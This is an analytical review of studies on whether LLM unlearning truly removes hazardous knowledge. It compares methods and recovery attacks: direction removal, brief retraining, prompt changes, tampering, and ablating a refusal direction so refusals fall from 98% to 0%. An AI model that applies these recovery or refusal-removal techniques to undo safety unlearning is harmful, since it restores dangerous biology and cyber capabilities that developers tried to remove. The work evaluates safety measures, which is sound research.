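Most of the experiments used Yi-6B, with arXiv abstracts and GitHub code as the text to forget. Xu and colleagues also tested a harder task, mathematical reasoning problems, with Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared gradient ascent and NPO (with and without retain terms) and training on random labels. The model received anywhere from one unlearning request to 100 in a row. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ on Yi-6B.

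After a single request, gradient ascent had changed the model very little inside. In the runs that Xu and colleagues plot, CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer, and relearning reversed the small changes. At the highest learning rate for this setting, 6 × 10⁻⁶, gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 58.2% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 49.5% on the retain set. The paper's summary of these runs understates the considerable loss on the retain set.

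Repeated requests had a much larger effect. The table shows accuracies after 100 requests, before and after relearning on the forget set. The RMU rows come from an appendix that uses the same task and protocol, and presumably also Yi-6B.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Yi-6B | 78.9 | not applicable | 65.5 | not applicable |
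| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78.3 | 81.2 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| NPO, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 51.0 | 82.7 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| RMU, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.9 | 79.8 | 58.6 | 64.6 |
| RMU, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.1 | 78.5 | 38.5 | 63.8 |
| RMU, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 45.5 | 5.1 | 56.8 |

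Gradient ascent at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ produces two models that look almost equally ruined, but with relearning the first recovers completely and the second hardly at all. The mean PCA distance for activations on the forget set already distinguished them before relearning, averaging 11.5 in the first model and 133.2 in the second. After relearning, it was 1.4 and 104.6. In the second model, CKA also dropped close to zero in most layers and stayed there, so training had disrupted the differences between the activations for different texts, which adding the same vector to all of them could not do.

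Gradient difference was hard to control. At 3 × 10⁻⁶ it left forget-set accuracy at 78.8%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it cut forget-set accuracy to 3.6%, but retain-set accuracy also fell to 3.1%. One might expect this from a loss whose forget term has no floor, because the retain term can offset the forget term only up to some point.

Xu and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of collapse with a simple model. If unlearning changes the weights of every layer a little, the effects on the output roughly add up. Small changes near the output can then ruin the predictions while the earlier layers still work. If the changes are large, each one also acts on activations distorted by changes in earlier layers, and the effects compound. They offer this as intuition for a simplified network, not as a proof about transformers.

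### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify the outcomes by two questions. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on both the forget set and the retain set. It is reversible if relearning restores almost all the accuracy on the forget set. The combinations are:

- Reversible and catastrophic: the model collapses on everything, but relearning repairs it, as with gradient ascent at 5 × 10⁻⁶.
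- Irreversible and catastrophic: the model collapses and stays broken, as with gradient ascent at 3 × 10⁻⁵.
- Reversible and not catastrophic: the model loses some accuracy on the forget set and easily regains it, which is how they describe most single requests.
- Irreversible and not catastrophic: the model permanently loses the target and little else. This is the goal of unlearning, and it did not occur in their main experiments.

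They do not set exact thresholds, and some cases are hard to classify. Their example of mild, reversible forgetting under repeated requests is NPO after six requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵. But in their table, forget-set accuracy was 71.6% after unlearning and 71.2% after relearning, so relearning did not restore any accuracy.

Irreversible forgetting is also weak evidence that a method removed specific text. Filling a model's weights with random numbers would be irreversible too, and no probe or subtraction would recover anything from it. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ comes close to this. After relearning, the model had 2.1% accuracy on the forget set and 1.8% on the retain set, and its activations on the retain set had moved nearly as far as those on the forget set (a mean PCA distance of 121.5 against 133.2). The change is deep, but it is not specific to the text the method was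 supposed to remove.

### Gradient ascent and NPO at the same strength

Xu and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent often causes large, irreversible shifts and that NPO keeps the activations more stable. The difference is less clear-cut when both methods use the same learning rates, as in these results for 100 requests on Qwen3-14B.

| Method and learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
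|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.4 | 77.0 | 40.4 | 10.6 |
| NPO, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 75.3 | 78.6 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| Gradient ascent, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 4.5 | 77.5 | 65.2 |
| NPO, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 30.1 | 45.2 | 49.5 | 41.6 |

At the moderate learning rate, relearning undid about 74% of the shift from gradient ascent and 68% of the shift from NPO. At the high rate, it undid about 16% of each. For this model, the learning rate affected reversibility much more than the choice of method. NPO mostly moved the activations less than gradient ascent did. At the moderate rate, NPO had also barely made the model forget anything, so a return to the starting point is unsurprising.

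NPO, like gradient ascent, can permanently destroy a model's mathematical ability. Qwen-2.5-7B originally solved 80.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After six unlearning requests at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, it scored zero with gradient ascent and 74.1% with NPO, and relearning raised both scores above 82%. After 100 requests at 5 × 10⁻⁶, it scored zero with gradient ascent and 0.4% with NPO, and both scores were zero after relearning.

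Xu and colleagues argue that mean PCA distance predicts whether a model can recover. It works well for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, but their appendix contains a counterexample. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at the lowest rate moved the activations on the forget set by 1.79 and reduced accuracy to 0.1%, and relearning restored 73.2%. NPO at the highest rate moved them by only 1.26, yet relearning raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%. Damage can therefore be hard to repair even when it does not appear in the activations' average position in two PCA dimensions.

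### Was the text remembered or learned again?

The relearning in these tables used the forget set itself, so Xu and colleagues also tried other text on a Yi-6B model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0.00% on the forget set. Relearning on the forget set raised that score to 79.2%, on an equal amount of retain-set text to 75.9%, and on unrelated text to 65.7%. With a tenth as much training text, the forget set raised it to 67.3%, but the other two sources restored almost nothing.

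The 65.7% may be weaker evidence than it looks that the forgotten text was still in the model. Abstracts and code have no questions to answer, so accuracy here is presumably the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. A model that had never seen these abstracts would still predict many of their words from its general knowledge of English and science. Unrelated text may have repaired that general ability without restoring any memory of particular abstracts. Xu and colleagues had no model trained without the forget set, so they could not measure how much accuracy general ability alone can provide.

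They also tried to restore the collapsed model without relearning. Rewording the inputs, adding a known jailbreak, supplying examples from the forget set and storing the weights at lower precision all left accuracy at 0.03% or less. Relearning then restored 78.2%. For this kind of damage, failed prompting attempts are weak evidence about whether the ability can return.

### A targeted loss that seemed to last

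At the highest learning rate, relearning after RMU recovered 56% of the accuracy Yi-6B had lost on the forget set and 86% of what it had lost on the retain set. After gradient ascent, relearning recovered 3% on each. RMU's lasting damage was therefore at least partly concentrated on the target, even though relearning had used the target text itself. The damage also extended beyond the target, since retain-set accuracy remained nearly nine points below the original. At the two lower rates, relearning restored the forget set completely or almost completely.

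Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted forgetting with WAGLE, which estimates which weights matter most for the forget set and updates only those. They used it with gradient difference for 50 unlearning requests. In one run on Yi-6B, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, then rose to 53.5%. Activations on the forget set moved about three times as far as those on the retain set, and stayed there. Results were similar on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, where forget-set accuracy recovered by only five and seven points.

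Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The "seemingly" is needed because they never retrained these models on the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. In the Yi-6B run, performance on the retain set also fell 12 points permanently, so calling the damage non-catastrophic understates it.

Even if the loss were permanent, it might not be removal as defined at the start. The unlearned model predicts the forget-set text far worse than the retain-set text, although the original model predicted it better. A model that had never read these abstracts should still predict their ordinary English about as well as that of other abstracts. An accuracy of 31.5% suggests that training damaged the model's ability to handle this kind of text, as well as removing its memory of these examples. Comparing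 the model with one retrained without them could settle this.

### Recoverable or destructive

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied the same trade-off through the model's input. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with an ordinary or a KL retain term, as well as RMU and a method that subtracts a weight change learned from the forget set. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, with material from news articles, the Harry Potter books and the biology part of WMDP.

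To find out which words in a question an answer depends on, they removed one token at a time:

contribution of a token = log-probability of the answer with the full question − log-probability without that token

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the answer still depended on the same words after unlearning. On the news questions, it did in 69.6% of cases where the model still answered correctly and in 35.4% of cases where the model no longer answered correctly. On WMDP the figures were 24.3% and 18.0%, a much smaller gap. They conclude that unlearning works by breaking the link between certain words and the answer. But any wrong answer is likely to depend on the question differently from a right one, so these figures don't show whether the broken link caused the wrong answer or the reverse.

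They also measured how many of the forgotten answers they could recover by changing only the prompt. The average across the six methods was 51.2% for news, 30.7% for the books and 54.4% for WMDP, but the rates varied widely between methods and topics. On news questions, they recovered 73.1% from NPO with ordinary retain training and only 9.5% from RMU. On WMDP, they recovered 63.4% from RMU and between 39.6% and 60.3% from the gradient ascent and NPO models.

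The WMDP rates are hard to interpret because some of the recovery may be luck. Each question has four possible answers, and the researchers tried several altered prompts per question. If they counted a question as recovered when any of these prompts succeeded, three independent random guesses would produce a rate of 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Applying the same procedure to questions the original model could not answer would show how much of the recovery is luck. Guessing is a smaller problem for the news and book questions because their answers are free text.

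Zhang and colleagues also trained somewhat longer than usually recommended and recorded how often the models gave irrelevant or meaningless answers. Early in training, NPO with a KL term left much of the knowledge recoverable, and later it destroyed the model's general ability. RMU was less destructive, but further training did little to reduce the recovery rate. No method had low rates of both recovery and destruction, which is the "dilemma" they describe and matches the missing fourth category in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

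They trace the destruction to the loss, which penalizes every token in the forget set. Gradient ascent on a sentence about a murder victim makes the victim's name less likely, but also common words such as "when", "did" and "get". In a collapsed model, removing any word from the question made practically no difference to the output.

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that running RMU or NPO on a random 5% of the forget set, for more rounds, lowered benchmark performance about as much as using all of it. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, even 1% was enough after more than 70 passes through the data. They attribute most of the effect to a few keywords.

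If training on a random 5% of the articles is enough, the model must also fail on questions whose answers appear only in the other 95%. Training cannot have removed those facts one by one, because the 5% did not contain them. It must have changed something that questions on the topic have in common, such as how the model responds to the topic's vocabulary. That change could disrupt the model's answers while leaving the facts intact, or it could damage everything the model knows about the subject, but it is not selective removal of the facts in the forget set.

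## The same internal tests run on several methods

In 2024 Łucki and colleagues made the first direct comparison between methods. They ran the same tests on three versions of Zephyr-7B, one treated with RMU, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO represented ordinary safety training. For each dangerous question, it trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. Nobody expects this to erase knowledge, so the DPO model gives an idea of the test results for a model that has only learned not to answer.

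The RMU model was the one Li and colleagues had released, which was trained on running text. For the NPO and DPO models, GPT-4 turned the forget-set papers into multiple-choice questions. DPO used the correct options as rejected answers and refusals as preferred ones. NPO used only the rejected answers, with a retain term based on harmless questions and conversations. Unlike the RMU model, the NPO and DPO models were therefore trained on questions much like those in the test.

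### Five tests on Zephyr-7B

The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, with MMLU in brackets where the paper reports it. The original model scored 64.4% (58.1%).

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 29.9 (57.1) | 29.5 (52.1) | 27.9 (49.7) |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| One direction removed per layer | 64.7 (57.3) | 45.1 (45.6) | 50.7 (46.7) |
| Selected weights set to zero | 54.0 (56.5) | 40.4 (50.0) | 50.4 (50.4) |
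| Retraining, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 (58.0) | 47.4 (53.3) | 57.3 (51.2) |
| Retraining, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

These are the recovered gaps:

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Direction removal | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 5 forget-set examples | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 10 retain-set examples | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

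The logit lens ranks the methods in nearly the opposite order from the other tests. Direction removal restored all of the RMU model's lost accuracy, even though the lens alone suggests that RMU removed almost all of the knowledge and DPO less than half.

The two results fit together if the lens mostly detects where in the model the block occurs. RMU's early disturbance keeps the later layers from computing the answers. The DPO model probably computes many of the answers and then suppresses them near the output, so the lens can read them before that point. Łucki and colleagues write that unlearning removes knowledge from the residual stream more effectively than safety training does. That is true, but for RMU it is little evidence of what the weights still contain.

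In RMU, a single direction left 30% of the effect in place, and most or all of that turned out to be disturbance the direction had missed. The same could be true of what remains of NPO's effect.

For the pruning test, the researchers looked for weights that mattered for the forget set but not for MMLU. They set 2.0% of the weights to zero in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model, more than twice the share in the RMU model. The NPO model still recovered the least.

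Retraining used multiple-choice questions for the NPO and DPO models but running text for the RMU model. Practice with these questions might undo what NPO and DPO had taught the models about the format, whether or not it restores their knowledge of biology. Still, the ten retain-set examples contained none of the tested knowledge, and retraining on them lowered MMLU by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models returned to their original WMDP-Bio accuracy.

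### Does NPO go deeper, or does the test break the model?

NPO had the lowest recovery in every test except the logit lens. Łucki and colleagues say it "shows signs of deep unlearning" and suggest that gradient ascent might be a promising way to remove dangerous knowledge. They also note that their NPO model lost more general ability than the RMU model.

The signs of deep unlearning are doubtful, though, because direction removal itself damaged the NPO model's general ability, as its MMLU score shows.

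A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The original model scored 33.1 points above chance on MMLU, and the NPO model scored 20.6 points above chance after direction removal, or 62% as much. Suppose the damage affected all subjects equally. A model that still had all its dangerous biology would then score about

25 + 0.62 × (64.4 − 25) ≈ 49%

on WMDP-Bio. The NPO model scored 45.1%, so general damage could explain most of its shortfall. For the DPO model, the same calculation gives about 51%, and it scored 50.7%. Damage need not spread evenly, of course, so this is only a reason not to take 0.45 at face value.

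The results also depend on how the researchers estimated the directions. When they estimated them by comparing the NPO model's activations on dangerous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text, without using the original model, accuracy rose to 49.4%, a recovered gap of 0.57. For DPO, an appendix reports 56.1% on what seems to be the same test that the main table lists at 50.7%. The appendix figure would raise DPO's recovered gap from 0.62 to 0.77.

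On cybersecurity, the test failed for NPO. Removing the directions at all layers left the model at 23.4% on WMDP-Cyber and 25.6% on MMLU, so it was guessing at everything, and the low WMDP-Cyber score doesn't show that NPO had removed the knowledge beyond recovery. Removing only one direction, at layer 15, raised WMDP-Cyber from 32.7% to 35.0% and left MMLU at 55.4%. The original model had scored 42.6% on WMDP-Cyber, so this recovered about a quarter of a small gap of 9.9 points.

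The methods do seem to act in different places. Removing the direction at layer 7 alone recovered most of the RMU model's lost accuracy, but in the NPO and DPO models, doing so at any single layer never raised WMDP-Bio accuracy above about 38%. The researchers conclude that every layer can detect dangerous input to some extent. NPO's effect is evidently more spread out than RMU's, but it could still be a disturbance rather than a removal of knowledge.

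### NPO confined to three layers

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* repeated the per-layer test on nine models and got a very different result for NPO. It compared three RMU-type methods with NPO, DPO and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. It tested each of the last three once with a KL retain term and once with a mean squared error (MSE) term, which penalizes squared changes in the log-probabilities of retain-set text. The original model scored 64.5% on WMDP-Bio.

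| Method | Unlearned | Biology directions removed | Recovered gap | Cybersecurity directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 64.0 | 0.99 | 61.2 |
| Adaptive RMU | 29.4 | 64.8 | 1.01 | 61.4 |
| RSV | 27.8 | 61.9 | 0.93 | 50.4 |
| NPO, KL | 28.8 | 62.4 | 0.94 | 55.5 |
| NPO, MSE | 27.0 | 61.0 | 0.91 | 60.5 |
| DPO, KL | 29.1 | 59.7 | 0.86 | 60.5 |
| DPO, MSE | 28.0 | 55.1 | 0.74 | 46.4 |
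| SimNPO, KL | 26.5 | 62.2 | 0.94 | 61.6 |
| SimNPO, MSE | 27.6 | 61.2 | 0.91 | 61.7 |

Here direction removal recovered more than 90% of what NPO had seemed to remove, compared with 45% in the earlier study. The most likely reason is the choice of weights to train. This study trained only layers 5 to 7 for every method, as RMU does, while Łucki and colleagues report no such restriction for NPO. If training can change only those layers, the facts that later layers supply stay in place, and the loss can only stop the model from reaching them. The two studies also used different training data and retain terms, so this explanation isn't proven. Training NPO on the same data, with and without the restriction, would show whether the restriction causes the difference.

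If the explanation is right, whether NPO hides or removes knowledge depends on which weights the developer lets it change. The same loss can produce an effect that is almost entirely reversible or one that is less so.

The table has no MMLU scores and no control with a random direction. The missing MMLU scores would matter more if the result were low, but a badly damaged model could hardly get 62% of these questions right. The control would have been a useful check, though a random direction had no effect on the RMU version of Gemma-2-2B.

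The last column of the table shows that removing those directions restored most of the *biology* accuracy, which is surprising because the researchers estimated them from cybersecurity questions. In the NPO model with the MSE term, this recovered 0.89 of the gap. All nine models had unlearned both topics, and most seem to have learned one general reaction to forget-set text instead of a separate one for each subject. In RMU, this could be because the target vectors point in broadly the same direction. NPO has no target vector, so a shared disturbance can also arise when the loss doesn't specify one.

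### Why NPO might act like added noise

The same study offers a theory of what the two families have in common. Let ℓ(h) be the model's loss on a forget-set text, as a function of the activation h at some layer, and add a small random vector v with mean zero and variance μ in every coordinate. A second-order approximation gives

average of ℓ(h + v) ≈ ℓ(h) + (μ/2) · Tr(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to h, and its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of its diagonal entries. The first-order term drops out because v averages to zero. If the loss curves upward around h, the trace is positive, so random noise raises the loss on average. RMU raises the loss by adding something like noise, while NPO raises it directly. The researchers conclude that the two methods are in effect equivalent, and that NPO puts noise into the activations.

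The second half of this doesn't follow. Noise raises the loss, but so do many other changes, including precisely deleting the right facts. The derivation also assumes a small vector with mean zero, whereas RMU adds a large one that is nearly the same each time.

The study's measurements are more persuasive. For a layer g, let J(h) be the matrix of slopes of its output with respect to its input, and let ξ be random noise of a fixed size. The noise sensitivity is

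average of ‖J(h + ξ) − J(h)‖² / ‖J(h)‖² on forget-set text

At layer 8 it was well below the original model's value for both the RMU-type and the NPO-type models. Layer 8 kept its original weights in all of them, so the drop must come from the activations that reach it. Longer activations could explain the drop, since noise of a fixed size changes a long vector relatively little. RMU is known to lengthen activations, but the study doesn't report the lengths. If NPO lengthens them too, both methods leave a disturbance right after the trained layers, which would explain why direction removal works so well on both.

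### Six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct

An unreviewed study from 2026 extended direction removal to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. One version each came from RMU, NPO and gradient difference. Two more used RMU and NPO with an extra training term (ILU) meant to make unlearning survive later training. The sixth used IDK-AP, which trains the model to say "I don't know" on the forget set while preserving its other answers. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

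| Method | Unlearned | Direction removed | Recovered gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 0.57 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 0.64 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 | 42.1 | 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | none confirmed | – |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | none confirmed | – |

MMLU stayed about the same. Removing random directions or a matched control direction recovered nothing significant. For the four methods other than RMU and ILU-RMU, the study tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method and reported the best. Picking the best of 16 noisy scores can add perhaps two points by luck, which is far too little to explain NPO's gain of 30 points and probably too little to explain IDK-AP's gain of seven.

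NPO recovered slightly more than RMU here, whereas RMU recovered more on Zephyr-7B. The study followed Arditi and Chughtai's procedure, so the 43% that did not return for RMU may again be disturbance that their kind of direction misses. The same may be true of the two methods without a confirmed recovery. Gradient difference had also reduced the model to chance on MMLU, so that model is a poor subject for this test.

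The study also tested whether the model still had the knowledge but was refusing to share it. Earlier research had found that removing one direction can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. If unlearning used the same mechanism, removing that direction should make the model's biology knowledge accessible again.

This could only be tested properly on the ILU-RMU model. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 0% on harmful requests that weren't used to find the direction. WMDP-Bio accuracy didn't improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Łucki and colleagues had argued that unlearning is not different from safety training. That still holds in the sense that similar tests undo both, but the block and the refusals seem to be separate mechanisms in this model, since removing the refusals left the block in place.

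The refusal test failed for the remaining models. Removing the direction only partly stopped the RMU model from refusing. Unlearning had already cut the IDK-AP model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%, so there were no refusals left to remove. The gradient difference, NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote text too degenerate to classify. Unlearning had evidently changed much more in these models than their knowledge of pathogens.

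### Retraining on arithmetic

The study then retrained all six models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Arithmetic is further from dangerous biology than the texts in earlier experiments, so it is even less likely to teach the models the answers.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
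| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

After retraining, the RMU model regained 92% of its lost accuracy, compared with 57% after direction removal. This supports the suspicion that the 43% direction removal didn't recover was still in the weights. NPO regained 48%, less than it had from direction removal. The ILU term seemed to help RMU resist retraining, since the model regained 61% with it and 92% without it.

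The study treats the result for gradient difference as confounded, because MMLU rose by 30 points along with WMDP-Bio. The rise therefore doesn't show that a targeted block was removed. But math word problems cannot have taught the model about pathogens. It seems more likely that gradient difference had disabled the model in general, and that much of its biology knowledge, dangerous and harmless, was still there when it started working again. It is unknown how much of the 54.1% a generally competent model could get without any dangerous knowledge.

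IDK-AP recovered least in both tests (0.19 and 0.14). This could mean that it removed more of the knowledge, or that it blocked access in a way neither test undoes. Its MMLU score also fell to 41.1% after retraining, so the retrained model was less able to answer questions using any knowledge that remained.

### Right letters and bad explanations

The study's main caution is that a model can recover its WMDP score by favouring the right options without being able to say anything sensible about them. The NPO model is an extreme example. Direction removal more than doubled its score, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the input.

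The study's author doubts that this counts as genuine recovery. Whether it does depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would get nothing from incoherent text. But the score is good evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights, because, as with RMU, the answers can't have come from the subtracted direction. The incoherence shows that NPO also damaged the model's ability to write, and subtracting this direction didn't repair that.

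For RMU and ILU-RMU, the author had the models explain their answers and sorted a small sample by hand. "Changed" answers were wrong before direction removal and right after it, while "unchanged" answers were right both times.

| Answers | Sound reasoning | Right option, no support in the text | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, unchanged | 63% | 0% | 37% |
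| ILU-RMU, changed | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, unchanged | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40 to 47% of the changed answers had sound reasoning behind them. This doesn't justify halving the recovered gap, because the reasoning was sound only 60 to 63% of the time even when the answer had been right all along. For the original Llama model, only about 7% of explanations were contradictory. Much of the bad reasoning therefore comes from lasting damage to the unlearned models, as the author also concludes.

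Guessing explains some of the rest. Suppose the RMU model, after direction removal, knew 38.5% of the answers and guessed the others. It would score

0.385 + 0.615 × 0.25 ≈ 0.539

which is its measured accuracy. Among the answers that changed from wrong to right, about 29% would then be lucky guesses, with no reason to expect a sound explanation. These don't inflate the recovered gap much, because at the same time some earlier lucky guesses turn wrong. The changed answers are simply a sample that contains a lot of luck.

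### A forget-topic word as a trigger

RMU and NPO seem to share a removable direction as one signature. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* found a second, which can be detected without access to the activations. It took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with the name of a virus that is common in the forget set. In one example, the question is about compression of a facial nerve, and the virus is plainly not the answer.

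This makes the questions slightly easier for the original model, because it can rule out one option immediately. The unlearned models did much worse. The last column gives their accuracy on the altered questions after an extra kind of training with random noise.

| Model | Normal MMLU | Virus name added | Virus name added, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
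| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO, KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO, KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO, MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO, KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO, MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

The NPO model with a KL term fell almost to chance on questions that it could otherwise answer about as well as the original model. RMU-type models generally lost less accuracy. Neither result shows up in normal MMLU scores. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* likewise found that unlearned models lose harmless knowledge in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture.

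The researchers compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the input. In unlearning, the triggers are words from the forget set. The model learns to associate these words with disturbed activations in any context, because training never taught it to check whether the question is really about viruses.

Łucki and colleagues had seen this in their RMU model. In a question about virulence, the layer 7 activations looked normal up to the first token of that word. From there on, nearly all the tokens had activations with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to one another, unlike in the original model. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began sensibly, advising the user to wash their hands, and then drifted into nonsense. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which each mildly suspicious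 word the model writes adds to the disturbance.

An accidental control strengthens the case that unlearning causes the effect. When the noise study trained NPO (with the MSE term) while randomly switching off some activations, unlearning mostly failed. Average accuracy on the two WMDP subjects was 51.9%, against 54.4% for the original model. The virus name also had almost no effect as a trigger in this model, which scored 58.7% on the questions containing it.

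The trigger is good evidence against removal as defined at the start. We would not expect a model never trained on the forget set to fail a question about facial nerves because the prompt names a virus. The trigger also proves that these models can have knowledge they are unable to use, since they answer the same anatomy question correctly when the name is absent. It doesn't prove that the dangerous biology is still in the model but blocked in the same way, because a method could both delete those facts and create the trigger.

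### What noise training does to the trigger

The researchers' remedy changes the retain-set part of training, where the unlearned model normally has to match the frozen original on harmless text. They first add a small random vector to the original's activations at one layer, so the model has to match a slightly noisy target. They hope this will make the model react less sharply when a forget-set word disturbs its activations.

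The table shows that noise training helped every method, but unevenly. DPO with the MSE term recovered almost completely, while NPO with the same term gained only three points. Scores on normal MMLU fell only slightly. The paper's theory gives an approximate probability that noise training cancels the effect of a forget-set word, but that probability never exceeds one half, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

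Noise training no longer helped RMU when the phrases were longer. With 16-word passages from the forget set in place of the virus name, the RMU model scored 41.8% without noise training and 41.4% with it. NPO with the KL term still improved, from 31.2% to 38.2%.

Noise training did not make the knowledge harder to recover. After direction removal, the noise-trained models scored 59.4% on WMDP-Bio for RMU and 61.7% for NPO with the KL term, close to the results without noise training. They also relearned the material faster. A developer could therefore fix the behaviour that reveals hidden knowledge and leave the knowledge as accessible as before, so the absence of a trigger is weak evidence of removal.

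### Traces on ordinary questions

The trigger experiments show what happens when a forget-set word appears. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) looked for differences when no such word appears. It collected activations from 3,000 answers to MMLU questions and computed their leading singular vectors, the directions along which the activations extend most.

For NPO, the position along the first of these directions at the last layer was alone enough to clearly separate the unlearned model from the original. RMU left a fainter trace. Examining it required the first three directions, and the differences were clearest in the layers that RMU had modified.

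The separation may come partly from the methods' loss functions. RMU's retain loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model. NPO's retain term acts on predictions, so the activations can change as long as the output stays much the same. Some of the separation may also come from differences in what the models wrote, if each model processed its own answers.

This kind of trace suggests that NPO changes how the model handles text in general, whereas most of RMU's effect appears only when the dangerous topic comes up. The trace doesn't directly show whether the dangerous knowledge survived. Direction removal compares the two models on forget-set text. For an NPO model, the average difference there will include changes unrelated to the topic, and subtracting them may be part of what damaged the NPO version of Zephyr-7B.

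## What brief retraining restores, and what that proves

Unlike direction removal, retraining doesn't depend on estimating the right direction, because gradient descent makes whatever weight changes help the model predict the new text. Researchers can therefore use it to test methods that work in different ways, including representation rerouting. But the results are harder to interpret, because retraining can also teach the model new facts.

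### Eight methods on one model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the widest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology papers as the forget set and Wikipedia articles (the WikiText collection) as the retain set. They did not test NPO. Five of the methods were RMU, rerouting, ELM, gradient difference and RepNoise. The other three were:

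- RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the activations during unlearning to bring out the unwanted ability and trains against it
- PB&J, which projects activations so as to do the most harm on the forget set and the least elsewhere
- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), which simulates brief retraining during unlearning and trains the model to withstand it

They ran eleven tests on each model. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by adding learned vectors to its embeddings or activations, setting some weights to zero, or retraining it in one of three ways. The table shows the highest WMDP-Bio accuracy that any tampering test produced. MT-Bench, given here out of 10, requires long written answers, so a model that can't write fluently does badly on it.

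| Method | WMDP-Bio before | After strongest tampering | Recovered gap | MMLU | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 71 | – | 64 | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 0.91 | 61 | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 1.02 | 59 | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 64 | 0.85 | 63 | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 0.70 | 59 | 6.8 | 0.84 |
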